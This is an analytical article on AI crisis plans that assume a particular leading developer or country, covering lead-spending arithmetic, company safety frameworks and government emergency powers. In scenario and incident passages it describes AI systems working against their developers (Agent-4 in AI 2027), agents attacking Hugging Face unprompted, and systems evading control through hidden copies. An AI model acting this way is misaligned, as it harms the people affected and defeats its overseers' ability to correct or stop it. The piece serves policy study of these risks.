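# AI crisis planning that assumes a particular lead developer or leading country

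## What these plans are and whom they expect to be in front

An AI crisis plan is a set of actions that a company, government or research group prepares for a dangerous jump in AI capability. Typical actions are pausing a training run, moving staff and hardware onto safety research, guarding a model against theft, or asking a government to restrain competitors. The plans cover the crunch period, the months or few years just before and during the arrival of AI that can transform the economy or do most AI research itself. AI that does AI research could speed up its own development, which might leave people very little time to find out whether the new systems are safe.

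Many of these plans assume that a particular company, country or group of companies will have the most capable AI when the time comes to act. Planners do not always state this leader assumption. It takes three forms, which fail in different ways.

Some planners write for one company, either a real one or a typical "leading lab". Such a plan works at that company or at one with similar enough staff, management and outlook. Other planners assume only that the leading company will be in a particular country, nearly always the United States. Their plans would still work if Anthropic overtook OpenAI, but not if Alibaba did, because they rely partly on American laws and agencies.

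The remaining form assumes that a small group of Western developers will be in front. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that staff at those four companies had called for Washington's help with a slowdown plan. If the four slowed down together, their order would matter much less than whether anyone outside the group was close enough to pass them. *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gives some reason to doubt that the group's lead is safe, because it counts a number of organisations in both the United States and China near the edge of AI capabilities.

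### Basic terms

The frontier is the highest level of general AI capability anyone has reached at a given date. It includes models that developers haven't released, so outsiders may learn of a new frontier months late. A lead is the gap between one developer or country and the next, usually given in months of progress.

Compute is the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training runs are usually measured in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ of them. Developers also need compute after training, to test new ideas and to run the AI systems that help with research. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast in the form of a story, the leading company spends a quarter of its compute on experiments and another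 6 percent on running 250,000 copies of a model that writes code.

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send in requests, so it can watch for misuse, change the model or switch it off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer can then no longer withdraw it or control its use. In one episode of *AI 2027*, testers retrain a powerful model on data about biological weapons and find it alarmingly good at instructing amateurs. The model resists attempts to trick it, and terrorists can do little with it as long as it runs only on the company's servers. If the weights had been public, anyone with the hardware could have repeated the testers' retraining.

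Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers distill their own models to get cheaper versions. A competitor can also distill a closed model by collecting its answers, so keeping the weights secret slows followers down but doesn't stop them.

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for what it will do when its models reach certain levels of dangerous capability, such as skill at hacking. It commits only the company that wrote it.

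### From Magma to OpenBrain

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out an early and unusually explicit version of the company assumption in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022). He used a method he called nearcasting, which means answering strategic questions as though the decisive events were to happen soon, in a world much like the present one. His fictional company, Magma (the name comes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra), has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. It also has between six months and two years before there is much chance of anyone else deploying such a system.

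Magma faces two dangers. If it deploys its AI, the system may be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its makers did not intend, and may overpower them. Karnofsky called this action risk. If Magma holds back, a less careful developer may deploy something worse, which he called inaction risk. Magma therefore uses its months in the lead to train its systems for honesty and test them hard. If they seem safe enough, it uses them to do alignment research, find security holes before hostile systems exploit them, and help governments and other companies coordinate.

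Karnofsky wrote that he concentrated on the leading lab "purely for convenience", and that he would say largely the same things about other labs. This seems right for the techniques, since a company in third place can also examine the internal state of its models or set one AI to check another. But only a leader has six months to two years before someone else deploys. A company without that time has to choose between deploying a poorly tested system and watching a competitor do it. In a companion piece, Karnofsky added an imaginary international agency that tracks dangerous projects, and he assumed that both the agency and Magma, his fictional leading lab, were good actors. A real leader might not be as careful as Magma. *Planning for extreme AI risks*, a plan on the discussion site LessWrong, also sets out a strategy for Magma.

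His later playbook for reducing AI risk depends much less on a single leader. It has four parts (alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI lab, and information security), and he wanted each to do some good even if the others went badly. A lead of several months appears in the most hopeful version of the careful lab, which uses it to do large amounts of automated safety research. The section on standards contains the other forms of the assumption. Several top labs commit themselves to a voluntary standard, others follow to protect their reputations, and in the best case the United States or other governments enforce it abroad.

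Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, framed the lead as one held by a country. In his 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness", the United States, heading an alliance of democracies, leads the race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. He expected Western labs to be well ahead by default, with better algorithms that might within a few years be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. Two steps of his argument depend on that lead. The United States would use part of it for safety, for example by pausing for six months during the fastest progress, and would later use its position to impose safety rules on the rest of the world, much as it had promoted nuclear non-proliferation. He thought this possible with a two-year lead, but saw no margin for safety if the lead was only two months.

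Aschenbrenner did not regard the American lead as secure. He thought that Chinese chips were only two or three times worse than American ones for the money, that China was adding power stations far faster, and that American labs guarded their secrets so badly that Chinese spies could take the important algorithms. He treated American leadership as a goal that required better security and more building. He thought a safety treaty between the two governments was fanciful, since each would fear that the other was about to break out of it, and he called a healthy democratic lead the main hope and perhaps the only one. His argument offers little guidance on what to do if that lead does not exist.

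In *AI 2027*, the leading company is based in the leading country, the United States. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has the best models from the start, with the others three to nine months behind. Its Chinese follower, DeepCent, stands for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and other strong Chinese projects, as Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note. The gap between the two companies changes during the story.

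| Date in the story | DeepCent's distance behind OpenBrain | Position in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About six months | China has about 12% of the world's AI compute |
| August 2027, after Chinese spies have stolen an OpenBrain model | Two months | OpenBrain 20%, all US companies 70%, China 10% |
| December 2027, in the "slowdown" ending | None | OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute |

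In AI 2027, researchers at the fictional US company OpenBrain find signs in the autumn of 2027 that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. The safety team wants to shelve it. Others answer that the evidence is circumstantial and that a pause could hand the lead to China, which is only two months behind. A committee of company managers and government officials has to decide, and the story has a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending depending on its choice.

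In the slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four for caution. OpenBrain returns to older models and builds a more transparent one, Safer-1, which speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. As DeepCent narrows the gap, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the US government powers over private industry for national defence, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five strongest trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent. By December the slowdown has used up OpenBrain's entire lead, but the company has the hardware to build a new one.

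This is a way round Aschenbrenner's objection to a two-month lead, but the President can rescue OpenBrain only because it and the companies that give up their chips are all American. If DeepCent had been in front and had found the fault in its own model, he could not have given such an order. Kokotajlo and colleagues presented the story as a forecast, after about 25 tabletop exercises, and warned that *AI 2027* recommends neither ending. That is a fair defence against anyone who reads the slowdown as policy advice. The scenario is still useful to planners because it follows a safety decision far enough to show who bears the burden of it.

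### Why planners choose a leader

One reason is access. A plan needs people to carry it out, and those who write about AI safety often know staff at the large Western companies or have worked there themselves. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky argued that a frontier company can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures that others might adopt, trying out policies that regulators could later require, and gathering data on what advanced AI can do. A company in second or third place can do all of this. Access is therefore a good guide to where planners can have an effect, but it isn't evidence about who will lead.

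Planners also want a plan specific enough to carry out. No one can act on "slow down if the tests look bad" until someone has decided which company slows down, how many months it can spare and which officials it should call. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues more generally that although an ideal strategy would work in every scenario, any given strategy will more likely work in some and fail in others, so planners have to decide which scenarios are more probable. This is a sound argument for picking a leader and planning in detail, but it does not show that every planner should pick the same one.

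The best evidence for an American lead is the country's advantage in chips. The US government restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and Kokotajlo and colleagues assumed that American companies would have seven times China's compute because of such limits. Egypt Independent reported that some leading Chinese developers have warned that their country may have fallen further behind at the frontier, and that experts pointed to restricted access to advanced chips. But similar confidence in an American lead has been misplaced before. Fortune (2026) recalled that the industry was convinced American models were unassailable when DeepSeek released its reasoning model in January 2025, which was not far behind the best. The chip advantage also favours an American leader over a Chinese one without helping to predict whether that leader would be OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

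If a plan assumes the wrong company will lead, the managers who agreed to listen work for a developer that isn't in front, and the safety framework doesn't bind the one that is. If it assumes the wrong country, the planner also loses the legal powers the plan relied on, which rules out a rescue like the one that saves OpenBrain. And if several developers arrive at about the same time, a plan that depends on using a lead for safety work has no lead to use, even if the planner named the right company.

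## Plans that spend the leading developer's lead on safety

A developer that is ahead can slow down for a while without losing its place. It can stop or slow the training of more capable models and assign researchers and chips to finding out whether its existing models are safe. Planners often call this burning the lead. A developer level with its competitors can do the same work, but they will pass it almost at once, and a company that didn't slow down will then have the most capable AI.

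The months of a developer's lead are more useful for safety late in the race than early. AI systems that can do research can also do safety research, so a month of work with them may achieve far more than a month did a year earlier. By then, people can also examine the systems they are worried about instead of guessing from weaker ones. Many plans of this kind therefore have the leader move fast at first and save its lead for later.

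### From ten years to nothing

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research sorted scenarios by how much political will there is to reduce the risk of AI takeover, and gave each plan a rough amount of time.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Several governments, in strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
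| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company, with limited compute | Little or none |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

He put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. Even so, he thought most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and managers of AI companies matter most.

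Only Plans B and C spend a lead on safety. Under Plan A, the main countries hold back together, so it matters less which of them was ahead when they agreed. Plan C requires the most, because the leading company must also have managers who will give up months of progress. Plan D needs only a few worried employees, but they must still work at the company that builds the decisive system or find a way to pass their results to it.

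Nick Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes a version of the scheme that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had been using internally. Under Plan B, the United States first builds a lead of at least a year, then develops the most capable AI it can still control and spends the lead on automated alignment research. It cooperates with willing AI projects and sabotages the others, including Chinese ones. Under Plan C, companies somewhat concerned about alignment gather as much compute as they can so that they have time to spend later. Plan D is an open race in which the leading company is unconcerned and a handful of its employees do what they can.

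Marsh thought Plans C and D were the most likely and Plan A the least likely. He also thought Plan A was much safer than Plan B, with perhaps half the existential risk or less, because he couldn't see how a country would get out of the race once it had entered. The United States might use its AI to impose its will on China, or hand control early to AI systems that might be misaligned. China might anticipate either move and escalate, possibly to war. The two countries might still make a deal, but by then each would have to track down years' worth of extra chips in the other. A government that builds a lead to spend on safety therefore gives its rival reason to fear that it will use the lead for something else. This objection applies to Plan B even if the planner is right about which country will lead.

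The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes what a company should do under Plan C as its AI grows more capable. It summarises draft notes written to accompany *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's later scenario. The notes assume that a responsible company leads by 1 to 12 months and will make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, although its managers lean towards carrying on.

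The company keeps increasing capability until its AI could, with some further work, automate both AI research and safety research, then pauses. It uses most of its lead to make these systems trustworthy, then hands them the management of later AI development. It keeps some of the lead in reserve because the AI systems will also need time to proceed safely. A company could pause earlier if it had an unusually large lead or doubted whether it could control its models up to the planned point.

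The notes also describe two cases in which the size of the leader's lead matters less. In the first, American companies coordinate well but guard their secrets badly, and most Chinese progress comes from leaked models and algorithms. Slowing down early then barely shrinks the American lead, because China slows too. The Americans could move at the pace China would reach by default, which the notes call "China match". In the second, the leading company lets itself be overtaken. It stops increasing capability, puts everything into safety, and gives its results to whoever takes the lead. That would show governments that the company meant its warnings, but the new leader might not use the results, and few chief executives would agree to the plan.

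The second of these is the only part of the plan that a company without a lead could copy. Even with the main plan, its designers say, misaligned AI takeover is arguably still the most likely outcome, since a few months make so little difference. They recommend the plan only as the best use of those months.

"The Checklist", a 2024 essay by Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, sets out a plan that depends more on the company staying near the frontier than on it leading. The essay's three chapters cover the periods before AI can replace people in remote work, once it can, and once it is broadly superhuman. In the first chapter, staying close to the frontier is perhaps the top priority, subject to strict safety rules. Bowman argued that useful safety research depends on access to frontier models, so Anthropic would lose most of its chance to contribute if it ran short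 of compute, botched a large training run or missed a change of method. He also hoped that a safe company near the frontier would disprove the claim that safety is commercially impractical.

Bowman's plan assumes that Anthropic is in second place. He wanted the company's safety framework to pass what he called the LeCun Test, after the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who is sceptical of the risks the framework addresses. If another developer adopted the same rules and put a sceptic in charge of them, it should still behave safely, or at least fail in public. However careful it is, a company in second place is the leader's nearest rival, and by staying close it shortens the time the leader can pause without losing its lead.

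### How long a lead lasts

The time a leader can buy follows from three numbers. Let L be the lead, in months of progress at the leader's old pace. The leader slows to a fraction r of that pace, while the nearest rival moves at a fraction f of it. After t months the leader has added rt months of progress and the rival ft, so the gap has shrunk to L − (f − r)t. It closes when

t = L / (f − r).

If f is no larger than r, the rival never catches up.

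| Case | L | r | f | How long the lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival keeps to the leader's old pace | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 12 months |
| The rival slows by a fifth | 6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20 months |
| A careless domestic rival is one month behind | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 months |
| The developer is really second | None | 0.5 | 1 | No time at all |

In the top row, the leader makes six months of progress in a year, so it ends the year six months behind where it would have been at full speed. Stopping for six months would have caused the same delay. As long as the rival keeps to its old pace, the leader can choose when to take its extra time but can't get more of it than the lead it began with. If the rival slows by a fifth, the extra time rises from six months to ten. Persuading a competitor to slow down a little can therefore add as much extra time as several more months of lead.

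The row with the domestic rival shows a problem for American plans. A company may be six months ahead of every Chinese developer but able to slow down for only two months, because a careless American rival is one month behind. If both companies slow down together, the limit goes back to 12 months. An agreement between American companies, or an order from their government, can therefore allow more time for safety work than anything the leader does alone.

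A developer that overestimates its lead does worse than these figures suggest. Suppose it believes it is six months ahead and plans a year at half speed, but its true lead is three months. A rival at full speed catches up after six months and is three months ahead by the end of the year. This mistake is easy to make when competitors keep their best models private. A prudent leader would also hold some of its lead in reserve, as the notes for Plan C advise. Reserving one of the six months shortens the half-speed period from 12 months to 10.

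The follower's speed may also depend on the leader's. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates the American lead in raw capability at 4 to 8 months, but says China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. For a six-month lead and a complete halt, that implies f of about 0.5, so assuming the follower always runs at full speed would understate the available time by half.

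The formula also assumes that both speeds stay constant, which may not hold when AI does research. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain swaps its 70-fold research speed-up for a 20-fold one, so r is about 0.29. A rival moving at OpenBrain's old pace would close a two-month gap in a little under three months. A company that slows down only once it has its most capable systems gets better help with safety research, but a competitor with similar systems may need only weeks to pass it.

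### What companies have promised about their rivals

AI companies have written the same reasoning into their own policies. In 2024, Bowman described Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a commitment to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to pause further deployment or scaling if the company couldn't show that its safeguards were good enough. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

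There is a good argument for the change. A company with no lead has no time to spend, and if it stops alone, the frontier keeps moving under someone else's control. But Anthropic has to judge its own lead when it has strong commercial reasons to keep going. If several developers adopted such a clause and were all within a few weeks of one another, each could correctly say it had no significant lead, and none would have to stop.

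OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has a different trigger. OpenAI may loosen its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that real-world risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI could use this clause whether or not it was ahead, because the trigger is a rival's release.

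That wording may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its model Astra came near a critical threshold for hacking ability. The new monitoring adds about 20 percent to compute costs. If this slowed research by a fifth, a rival working at full speed would need 30 months to catch up with a leader six months ahead, and five months to catch up with a leader one month ahead. A lead far too short for a long pause can therefore be enough for permanent precautions of this size.

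OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company is pacing development by pausing internal training or holding back models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Such standards give the company the same reason to stop whether or not it is the leading developer.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This isn't necessarily a slowdown in the formula's sense, because a company can withhold a model from customers while it trains the next one and uses both for its own research. Withholding a model does at least keep competitors from distilling it.

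The oldest promise about a rival, in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, works in the opposite direction to Anthropic's clause. OpenAI said it feared a competitive race that left no time for safety precautions, so it would stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

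If OpenAI is in second place, its promise to stop competing and help a safety-conscious leader could give that leader much more time. Suppose a careful leader is one month ahead of OpenAI and six months ahead of everyone else. If the leader slows to half speed, OpenAI catches up in two months. If OpenAI stops competing, the leader can stay at half speed for 12 months before the nearest remaining competitor catches up. But OpenAI would decide whether the leader was safety-conscious enough to deserve help, and a company that has spent years and many billions of dollars competing will easily find reasons for doubt. The promise also doesn't cover a careless leader, the case where outsiders would most want somebody to step in.

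### Amodei's limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed applying the idea of spending a lead to whole countries. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet.

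He proposed three steps. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Training would continue, but companies would take the time they needed to align and safeguard each model.

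Amodei didn't think slowing down would have made sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. By 2026 he considered them an almost endless source of insight. An extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

He argued that democracies should slow down by no more than the lead that American companies have over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. He therefore wanted the lead to be as large as possible, and believed that several measures could widen it over the next three to five years. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, listed these measures, including tighter limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, action against smuggling and remote use of data centres, and better protection of model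 weights.

The limit is arithmetically correct, but the US lead may not give him the time he wants. If China advances at the pace the United States kept before slowing down, an extra year or two requires a lead of 12 to 24 months, and the AI Futures Project estimates a lead of only 4 to 8. On the group's more favourable estimate, China would need a year to catch up if the United States halted, which is just enough for the lower end of his range. To get the second year, the United States would have to widen its lead first or persuade China to slow down as well.

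Amodei acknowledged a related difficulty in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic's strategy is to set an example that competitors feel pressure to match, which he calls a race to the top. This works best for the leading company, though he thinks it also works to some extent for a company that is behind. But a company that pushes to the front makes the whole field move faster, which may use up some of the time it hoped to spend on safety.

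President Trump rejected the call to slow down. Citing Reuters, Kumari reported his argument that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins". He also called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*. Even so, he and Amodei both want China to remain behind, as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out. Amodei is stricter on chips, since Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200. But Amodei would give up part of the lead to make the technology safer, while Trump treats any slowing as a loss.

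Trump's view leaves out the danger that American companies might lose control of their own systems, which is the reason for slowing down. His view would be hard to answer if the only danger were that China might win. It also matters to planners because a Plan B needs a willing US government, and in September 2026 the President was publicly against the idea.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, objected that nobody says how large a lead would be enough. On a trip to Washington, she met several people who wanted tougher export controls and measures against distillation so that the United States would be further ahead and more comfortable with pacing. None of them had a clear answer when she asked how far ahead was far enough, and she concluded that in practice the answer is always "further".

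She thinks the reason is partly psychological. Benchmarks have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet people in Washington keep finding other signs that China is about to win. One is electricity, which Aschenbrenner also stressed. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but Qian replied that electricity can't make up for China's lack of advanced chips. Another is talent, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked on AI at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. She warned that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

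Her replies are strongest for a slowdown that lasts months. Over the three to five years in which Amodei hopes to widen the lead, China could build more of its own chips, which would make its electricity more useful. Her main question is still fair. To run at speed r for T months, a leader needs a lead of T × (f − r). Planners can debate the rival's speed, but no one has said how many months the safety work will take, and without that number they can't tell whether a lead is sufficient.

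In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, thinks a research lead of a few months matters less than America's advantage over China in compute, which he puts at nine to one. Even if the two countries' AI systems were equally capable, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. He also estimates that a leading American lab has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times faster. On that basis f is about 0.53, and an American leader could work at half speed and lose little of its lead.

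This is probably too optimistic. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite having less compute, partly by learning from American models, so they must be progressing faster than their chips alone would suggest. Parrack concedes that the American lead can't be relied on while Chinese spies could steal models and methods, and he would use some of the time gained to improve security. He adds that sprinting also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose less ground than it appears to.

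In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed that the United States has room to take reasonable precautions and thought its lead was larger than Amodei did. He particularly doubted that China would push the frontier much further after catching up. If he is right, f falls as the rival catches up, and the leader risks less by slowing down for too long.

The AI Futures Project comes closest to answering Qian, with an illustrative calculation. It supposes that at full speed, the final stretch to AI that outperforms top human experts would take 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If the United States slowed down under strict safety rules while staying ahead of China, the risk might fall to about 40 percent. By those figures, using the existing lead for safety is well worthwhile but clearly not enough.

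## Government and industry arrangements, and which developers they reach

A company that finds a dangerous fault in its own AI can switch the system off. If its managers don't notice the fault, won't act or have already lost control, a government has to step in. Officials must then detect that something is wrong, attribute it to a particular system and operator, compel the people responsible to act, and contain the system if those people can't or won't. All four steps are harder if the developer is abroad.

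Detection depends mostly on the developer, whose staff may see a new model's behaviour months before anyone else. A government can require companies to report incidents, but a company will take that duty seriously only if it has offices, customers or money within the government's reach.

To attribute an attack to an AI model, investigators have to examine the suspected model and the records of what it did, and the developer normally holds both. Even a company investigating itself can take days. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Without OpenAI's records, a government would probably have needed longer.

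A government can force a company to act only if it has the legal power to fine the company, seize its property or arrest its managers. The US government has that power in San Francisco but has almost none in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its headquarters.

Containment happens wherever the computers are, which may not be the developer's country. A company in Paris can train a model in a rented data centre in Texas. The American authorities could cut the power there even if they had no control over the company, and before anyone had identified the developer.

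Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, writes that responders trying to contain an AI system operating worldwide can target any of the things it needs: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. For accidents, such as AI agents interacting too fast for people to supervise, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. For a system that deliberately evades control, he recommends increasingly severe measures, starting with isolating the system, then shutting down networks and finally power supplies. Responders must also remove the threat before restoring services, because hidden copies of the system could start up again.

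He concludes that no single country could manage a widespread incident without getting help from other countries or violating their sovereignty, even if the AI came from an American company. He also thinks that, unless regulation becomes much stronger, only developers are likely to stop a hostile system while the incident is still small. A plan that doesn't reach the right developer therefore misses the easiest opportunity to act.

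### Emergency plans

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, made an early attempt to plan such a response for the US government. They considered three emergencies: AI that speeds up AI research and escapes control, the theft of a powerful model's weights, and the public release of a model that can help people make biological weapons. They specified that the weights are stolen from a US-based developer. They implied that the developer is also American in the other two emergencies, since federal officials would need to question its staff and give it orders.

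In the loss-of-control scenario, the leading company's previous models have already made its research two or three times faster, and a new model makes it about ten times faster. The safety team asks for a slowdown. Managers refuse because a less careful competitor might build the same thing. Within a few days to a few months, the system far surpasses the best human scientists.

Wasil and colleagues wanted officials to interview researchers at the top three to five developers regularly, perhaps monthly, to catch the problem earlier. Government evaluators might also see warning signs in their tests, though companies gave them access voluntarily. Within 48 hours of detecting the danger, the government would halt development of the system, secure its weights and bring together experts on AI and national security. Later it might take over the most dangerous research and seek a treaty with China.

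If the developer were Chinese or French, most of this plan would fail. American officials couldn't interview its researchers every month, a worried employee would have little reason to call an American hotline, and an American order to stop would have no legal force. The plan could still detect some foreign emergencies through methods such as monitoring public discussion of AI breakthroughs, watching for sudden large purchases of AI hardware and using the intelligence services.

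A plan that correctly expects an American company to lead and be willing to pause can still fail if the crisis moves abroad. In the theft scenario, an American company has the best model and wants to pause, but a foreign power steals the weights and continues development. Wasil and colleagues saw few options for the federal government at that point short of major international coordination, so they focused almost entirely on prevention.

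Some of the plan's legal basis has also disappeared. Wasil and colleagues relied partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of powerful models to report their safety tests. They noted that under the order, a developer that noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal test did not have to tell anyone. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considered what would happen if the US government put AGI development in a single project that it controlled, without taking a position on whether it should. The government would be the developer, so it would no longer have to compel a private company. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever the project increased its computing by a set amount, and whenever a model showed any of a list of dangerous abilities. Both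 staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause.

For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggested copying CRITIC, a system American agencies have used since 1959 to send intelligence to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system would make detection and escalation very fast, but only for dangers that arise inside the project.

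She also noted that the Defense Production Act, which the President uses in *AI 2027* to take chips from trailing companies, might let the government control the computing supply tightly enough to prevent any American company outside the project from training a frontier model. Whether the Act allows this is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. The Act would not stop a foreign developer with its own chips. For that case, she proposed a separate geopolitics division, whose tasks would include planning for an adversary that builds AGI.

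The research organisation RAND published several studies of loss of control in 2025. In October it issued an outline for response planning by Boudreaux, Vermeer, Horton and Kalra, which Gruetzemacher describes as focusing on institutional and governance prerequisites. A government can prepare these, for example by deciding who is in charge, without knowing which company will cause the crisis, but it can prepare them only for itself. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study from the same month, reports on four runs of an exercise in which a simulated committee of the National Security Council had to recommend an American response to an AI crisis. Such exercises can show whether American officials would agree on what to do, but not whether a foreign developer would comply.

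Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, recommended that governments improve security around model weights and algorithmic techniques, and that developers build security into their systems from the start. These precautions can be in place before anyone knows where a crisis will begin, unlike an emergency order. However, they protect only the models of developers that adopt them.

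### Planning where the developers are foreign

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, had to plan for the UK's heavy dependence on foreign AI. Its September 2025 report, *Preparing for AI security incidents*, found that the UK government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" (quoted in Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). According to TIME, the report makes 34 proposals. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and ministers could compel them to share information and restrict public access to their models in an emergency. Officials would hold regular exercises.

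Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that the government should accept that dangerous models will be more widely used than it would like, and prepare for the consequences. This is sensible for any country that doesn't expect to have the leading developer. Britain can cut off its own users' access to a model, whether it comes from California or Beijing, but it can't stop the developer from training the model or using it elsewhere. The approach therefore works better against misuse in Britain than against a system already out of control abroad.

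Some British politicians want powers over data centres as well. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would allow ministers to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems in it, in an AI security or operational emergency. Computer Weekly reported that 11 MPs supported the idea but that the government had not endorsed it. ITPro has since described similar proposals in the House of Lords.

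Because this power would apply to the data centre, ministers could use it against any developer, including a Chinese one, whose model runs in Britain. They could also act before attributing the incident to anyone. But they couldn't use it against a British developer whose model runs in Virginia. Mark Boost, who heads the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that the powers would be a necessary safeguard but would solve only half of the country's security problem.

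To control data centres, officials must also know where the centres are and what they contain. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, says no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. If so, the US government would struggle to contain an unknown system even on its own territory.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) points out. Chinese authorities may therefore be prepared for a crisis at a Chinese developer, but foreign governments would have to rely on them.

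### State and European laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the compute of GPT-4. Its definition of a developer does not depend on nationality or where the developer is headquartered. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

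The law places further duties on large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, including that of affiliated companies. They must publish a safety framework and regularly summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could warn the state about a model before its release. Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

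New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also concentrates on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's measure, SB 315, has a size threshold too. These laws could apply to a large enough foreign developer that did business in the states, but a state attorney general would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no staff or assets there.

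Thresholds based on compute can also exclude important models. A common rule of thumb puts the operations in a training run at

C ≈ 6ND,

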